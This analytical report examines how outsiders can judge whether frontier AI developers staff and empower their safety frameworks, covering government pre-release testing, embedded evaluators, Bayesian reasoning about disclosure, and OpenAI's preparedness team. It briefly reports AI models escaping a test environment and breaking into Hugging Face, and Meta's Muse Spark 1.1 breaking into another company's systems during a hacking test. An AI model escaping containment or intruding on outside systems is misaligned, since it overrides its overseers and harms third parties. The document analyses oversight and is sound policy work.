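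SaferAI defends its scores by saying it chose practices that companies ought to document in public. It argues that any legal liability created by detailed promises is the kind of accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. A low score therefore means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. SaferAI adds that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with a thin document from a careless one.

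This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability. A regulator can't enforce a promise that a company never made, and SB 53's penalties depend partly on what the framework contains. The defence is much weaker if the scores are meant to show who does the work, because a company could double its testing staff or dismiss them all without changing its score.

The Future of Life Institute reduces the problem by including incidents and test results, but it says it still has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice and must assume that official reports are truthful. Reviewers for the previous edition, its *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already pointed to a persistent industry-wide gap between published governance frameworks and actual safety practices.

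### Government testing before release

Government testers have access to the model, so they can check some of a company's claims themselves. The main American body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which does not name Meta or Amazon.

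Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Specialists from several agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. Testing with safeguards reduced or removed could fill a gap for xAI, whose own staff tested Grok 4.1 with the same protective instructions that customers' versions receive.

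President Trump added a second route on 2 June, with an executive order on vetting the most advanced models, which PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. It works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to.
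3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which it can choose together with officials.

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the NSA's role and the 30-day period. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials therefore cannot use it to block a launch. The order's classified tests cover hacking, while CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says officials may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

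The White House presented the resulting framework to companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that Meta attended with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others, and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. A related Fortune headline also lists Microsoft. Neither source names xAI or Amazon, though either company could be among the "others".

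| Developer | CAISI testing agreement | August 2026 voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Apparently agreed |
| xAI | Yes | Not named |
| Meta | Not named in the May announcement | Agreed |
| Amazon | Not named in the May announcement | Not named |

A company that agrees to the review is not committing to submit every model. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which would exclude Amazon's Ergo and most of the leading Chinese models. Meta's Muse Spark is closed, so it could qualify.

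Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then the developer's staff will usually have finished most of their tests and assigned a risk level, so the government can check the result but has little chance to observe the process. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment with detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's own employees. Officials could learn from the logs which employees still handle a model shortly before release, but not who judged it safe.

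Testing can still expose weak internal work. Suppose Heron's developer reports that the invented model correctly answers 50% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and CAISI's testers get 70% from the same version. The testers would know that the company's team had missed something, but not whether the team was too small, had too little time or lacked a biologist, unless the company told them. The public might not learn about the difference, because the government can keep its results classified.

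### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outsiders observe the company as well as the model. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report.

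OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors brings in more kinds of expertise, but whether they can answer questions about staff depends heavily on the agreed scope, since an assessor who studies a model's internal workings may never see a launch meeting.

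Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers do not appear to have announced anything similar. They have hired outside testers for particular models, which gives those testers a narrower view. Such testing also needs supervision. According to a report in The Information that Nolan summarised, a mistake by Irregular, a security testing firm working with Meta, gave Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access during a hacking test, and the model broke into another company's systems. Because people outside Meta ran part of its cybersecurity testing, a count of Meta's own staff would miss some of the people who do this work.

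METR's work for Amazon shows how much the type of access matters. METR could judge whether the material Amazon supplied on the Nova models supported the company's conclusion, but it could not independently see who had chosen that material or whether anyone at Amazon disagreed. At Anthropic, METR could potentially follow a risk assessment from the first test to the final decision. It might then learn how many people were involved, whether a deadline cut their work short and whether their doubts reached the person who approved the release.

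Some developers may soon face yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor to check that they comply with the law. The Future of Life Institute lists it among state laws already in force or due to take effect. An auditor could ask for the names, minutes and records that current ratings lack, though a narrow audit might only confirm that the required documents exist. At Meta, the most useful record would be from any launch on which Wang and the Director disagreed.

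## What thin evidence about staff implies for credibility

When a developer reveals little about the people who run its framework, outsiders should be somewhat less confident that anyone is doing the work properly. How much less depends on how much the company usually reveals about its teams. Staffing is only part of what makes a framework believable, and a good evaluation report can restore much of the lost confidence.

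### Capacity, authority and accountability

People who call a framework credible may be referring to capacity, authority or accountability. Capacity means the developer has enough skilled people, time and computing power to run the tests. Authority means someone who has seen the results can stop a release. Accountability means someone outside the company would notice a breach and could make the company answer for it.

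Evidence that a company can find risks need not show that its safety staff can act on them, or the reverse. Suppose a developer employs forty testers, who find that its model gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon. If the head of product can launch the model anyway, the testers have the capacity to find the danger but no authority to stop the launch. A rival might give its safety officer an absolute veto but only two assistants, who would seldom find anything that led the officer to use it. A third company might have good testers and a powerful officer but publish nothing, so outsiders could not tell it apart from the other two.

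Real developers also have different mixtures of capacity, authority and accountability. Amazon's named evaluators are evidence of capacity, Meta's framework gives its Chief AI Officer clear authority, and xAI's testing agreement with the US government adds some accountability. But even with full authority to halt a launch, Meta's officer could lack a virologist to explain why halting it was necessary.

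Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose risk owners, board oversight and an independent audit function. The first two mainly concern authority. The audit function helps with accountability only if its findings reach someone outside the company. They address capacity elsewhere in the paper, asking that red teams have suitable expertise and adequate resources, time and access. A company could therefore fill every governance post they recommend and still have too few testers.

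### The argument from silence

The case for treating silence about staff as a bad sign has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Carrying out a framework takes skilled labour and judgement.
2. Outsiders cannot verify either one unless the developer discloses something about it.
3. A well-staffed developer has reason to disclose this, because regulators, customers and job applicants would think better of it.
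4. Silence is therefore likelier from a poorly staffed developer than from a well-staffed one, so it should lower confidence that the staffing is adequate.

The conclusion is about probability, so a few silent developers with excellent teams would not refute it. It also concerns capacity alone.

Economists have a stronger version of this argument, called unravelling. The developer with the best team discloses its size. The developer with the second-best team then looks worse than it is, so it discloses too, and this continues until only the worst are silent. This works if disclosure is easy, outsiders can check it and the audience punishes silence. These conditions are poorly met here, since few customers choose a chatbot based on how many specialists tested it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI left team sizes out of their answers to the Future of Life Institute, so silence about headcount alone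 does little to distinguish good developers from bad ones. It is more revealing when a developer doesn't disclose who tests, who decides and how long the work takes.

#### Does the work need many people?

A developer whose models are well behind the best may not need to assess them much, and a small team could handle a model that plainly cannot do anything dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of Microsoft's light testing of MAI-Thinking-1. But someone has to establish that the model is weak, and developers can get this wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,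 2026). The defence also becomes weaker as a developer's models improve, and it would not apply to Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

Software may also replace some of the labour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. If so, a count of employees would understate a developer's capacity, and its spending on computing power would be a better measure. People still have to make the hard decisions. OpenAI's new monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour during training, but the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

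Extra staff cannot solve every problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems on which scientists have no consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and failures to apply methods that experts already agree on. More testers would help most with the last kind. Even a large team could misjudge a model because nobody knows how to measure the danger.

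#### Can outsiders judge the work by its results?

Outsiders may not need to know about staff if they can read what the staff produced. Somebody had to run the tests in Meta's 150-page Muse Spark report, and a reader with the right training can judge whether they ran them well. A detailed report therefore deserves a good deal of weight as evidence of the work done.

Published reports are weaker evidence of judgement, because they usually give the conclusion that passed internal review without the doubts of people who were overruled. If Heron's two specialists disagreed about whether it had crossed a threshold, the published version might contain only the rating. Readers also cannot see which tests a hurried team never thought to run.

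#### Why a well-staffed developer might say nothing

Security is one legitimate reason for a company to disclose little about its safety staff and safeguards. Naming the person who guards a model's weights could expose that person to bribery or hacking, and details of the safeguards could help an attacker. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, which is consistent with this explanation.

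Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon scored above zero. They have some of the most valuable model weights to protect, yet they published something about how they protect them. A statement that eleven people test for biological risk would be less useful to a thief than an account of access controls, so security is a poor excuse for withholding staff numbers.

Poaching is also a real concern. OpenAI recruited its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, and Meta hired the founders of a security start-up. But a staff total without names would not help rivals much, because they can already find specialists through papers and professional networks.

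A company's silence about the size of its safety team is some evidence of thin staffing, since a company criticized for thin safety staffing has an unusual reason to publish the number. The best objection is that very large companies seldom publish the size of any small team. Microsoft and Amazon have hundreds of groups that they never describe, so their silence about this one may only be habit, which makes it weaker evidence.

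A company that spreads the work across existing offices has no single team to name, but it could still add up the time its staff spend on the framework and identify who coordinates the work. If nobody in the company can produce that total, it is less likely that anyone is keeping track of all the work.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can quantify these objections. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often well-staffed developers publish little about their staff.

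Suppose an outsider starts with 50% confidence that a developer's staffing is adequate. The developer discloses nothing about it. The outsider thinks that an adequately staffed developer would be silent with probability 0.3, and an inadequately staffed one with probability 0.8. The new confidence is:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27%

Now suppose the firm usually says nothing about its teams, so the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.35 ÷ 0.80, or about 44%. The silence is now much weaker evidence, because the firm would probably have said nothing about a good team either.

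The developer then publishes a detailed evaluation report. The outsider thinks an adequate team is three times as likely as an inadequate one to produce such a report. This step is easiest with odds. A confidence of 27% is odds of 0.375 to 1, and multiplying by three gives 1.125 to 1, or about 53%.

| Stage | Firm that usually describes its teams | Habitually silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% | 50% |
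| After silence about staff | 27% | 44% |
| After silence and a detailed report | 53% | 70% |

For the first firm, the evaluation report raises credibility slightly more than the lack of information about staff lowers it. A policymaker with time for only one should therefore read the evaluation report rather than search for the name of a team.

The factor of three may be too high. A small team could hire contractors to produce much of a report, and a skilled writer could make thin work look thorough. If an adequate team were only 1.2 times as likely as an inadequate one to produce the report, the estimate would rise from 27% to 31%. The calculation also treats silence and reporting as independent evidence, but one communications policy may govern both, so the 53% is rougher than it looks.

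Two careful people can also agree about what silence means and still disagree about the company, because they started with different levels of confidence. Someone who began with 80% confidence would still have 60% after the first firm's silence, while someone who began with 30% would have about 14%.

None of these figures measures whether staff have the authority to stop a launch. Suppose the outsider is 53% confident that the staffing is adequate and thinks an adequate team would have a 60% chance of being able to get a dangerous launch stopped. The chance that the developer has an adequate team with that power is then about 32%.

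### Promises and public proof

Wang and colleagues provide the best numbers on how far companies document what they promise. They broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The top six companies, which all scored at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The study did not cover xAI or any Chinese developer.

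Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The average of 53% therefore does not mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. Like the ratings of frameworks, these scores partly depend on how much companies write about their work.

OpenAI had the best record of documented promises in the study. But during 2024, the last year the study covered, it replaced the head of its preparedness team, who was carrying out some of those promises, without a public announcement. A strong record therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose such changes.

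Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report after six months on what each company did to keep each promise. If a company had agreed to describe its staff in such a report by a fixed date, its silence would be much more informative, because habit would no longer explain it.

Outsiders can rely less on evidence about staff in older industries because those industries have an agreed standard for results. Campos and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can design to that limit, and outsiders can eventually see from accident records whether a manufacturer misses it. AI developers mostly choose their own tolerance for risk and seldom state it as a number. There is also no long record of AI catastrophes to check them against,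 so outsiders rely on clues such as who did the testing.

Evidence on internal audit at AI companies is thinner. Campos and colleagues justify the audit function they propose by pointing to practice in other industries, and do not measure whether it catches more breaches at AI developers. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk governance out of their survey to keep it manageable, and warn that a topic with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand less well. It is reasonable to expect an independent auditor to help, but the evidence does not support a precise estimate of how much.

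### OpenAI's well-known and unstable unit

A prominent preparedness unit does not necessarily make a framework credible, as OpenAI's case shows. In 2023 OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit that it was setting up a Preparedness team. The team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team at the company. Outsiders learned this weeks later from his LinkedIn page, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI.

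By then, OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put governance under a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI revised that April, the group makes recommendations that leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework did not list the group's members, but OpenAI named its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, when the newsletter Obsolete asked. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that even staff could not tell "what we had promised, if we had done it".

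In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $550,000 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Scandinaro got the job in February 2026, so the post appears to have been empty for most of a year, during which outsiders would have been wrong to assume that this famous team had a head.

The unit changed again in the summer. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive responsible for both research and safety would replace the departing head. Agarwal had also left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

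OpenAI denied it, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree on this arrangement and that OpenAI had not previously named Jain as the executive in charge. The two sides disagree about whether several subject leaders with one boss still make up a team. If outsiders can't settle that at one of the most closely watched AI companies, a named unit is weak evidence on its own.

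OpenAI then made its most restrictive safety decisions so far. On 7 August it concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), company policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that level, and the pause that followed was its first over safety. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

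At the end of that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model failed internal safety tests, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. The company had expected to launch it in October. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

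These decisions are good evidence of authority, and they came when the unit looked weakest. The timing does not prove that breaking up a team is harmless, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in and its leaders may have acted under public pressure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Staff can therefore have some influence over a company's leaders even when its formal procedures give them little.

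When David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He blamed its rush from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His complaint was about how the company used its capacity, so a larger team would not necessarily have resolved it.

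Journalists could still follow these changes because OpenAI had announced a Preparedness team. Nobody can write a comparable history of the people who set Microsoft's risk levels. The Preparedness team made OpenAI somewhat more accountable even while the team was unstable, which is a reason to want other developers to name theirs.

### The disclosures that would help most

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wants outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). By that standard, facts that an auditor could check count for more than general descriptions of a safety culture.

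| Disclosure | What it is evidence for | Details that would make it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Capacity | Full-time equivalents for each area of risk, with contractors counted separately |
| Budget | Capacity | Working days and computing power spent on testing each model |
| Reporting lines | Authority | Who sets the testers' deadlines and pay, who can overrule them, and who then hears about it |
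| A refusal to release | Authority, and accountability if outsiders can check it | The test the model failed, the limit it missed, and who made the decision |

Headcount is the easiest measure to inflate, because a company can relabel content moderators as safety staff. Counting full-time equivalents by area of risk would make this harder and let readers see, for example, if a company had thirty people on cybersecurity and one on biology.

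Companies can disclose specific budgets without giving secrets away. OpenAI disclosed that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches. Although this figure covers monitoring rather than testing, outsiders can see from it that the company committed substantial computing power, and an attacker would learn little from it.

Reporting lines are easy to publish and pose little security risk, so a company has few good excuses for leaving them out. Omitting them should hurt its credibility more than omitting headcount. A useful disclosure would cover the awkward cases, such as whether a tester who objects to a launch can take the objection to the board when the head of research disagrees.

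A documented refusal is the strongest of the four, because the company gives up a product to make it. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, which left it with one fewer product to announce there. If such a refusal is four times likelier at a company whose safety staff have real authority, again an illustrative figure, it would raise an outsider's confidence in that authority from 50% to 80%. The absence of a refusal is weaker evidence against that authority. A company that has never refused a release may have ignored its testers, but it may also have fixed each problem before launch or built only models that passed.

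A press statement is not enough, because a company could cancel a disappointing model and cite safety. The record should include the limit that staff set before the test, the result, the testers' recommendation and any disagreement. Companies may already write much of this down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting its legal duties, requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI could publish a similar record, with dangerous details removed, when it decides that the risks are unacceptable. Among the developers covered here, MiniMax has come closest to publishing such a record with its disclosures about M4, but it did not identify who made the decision.
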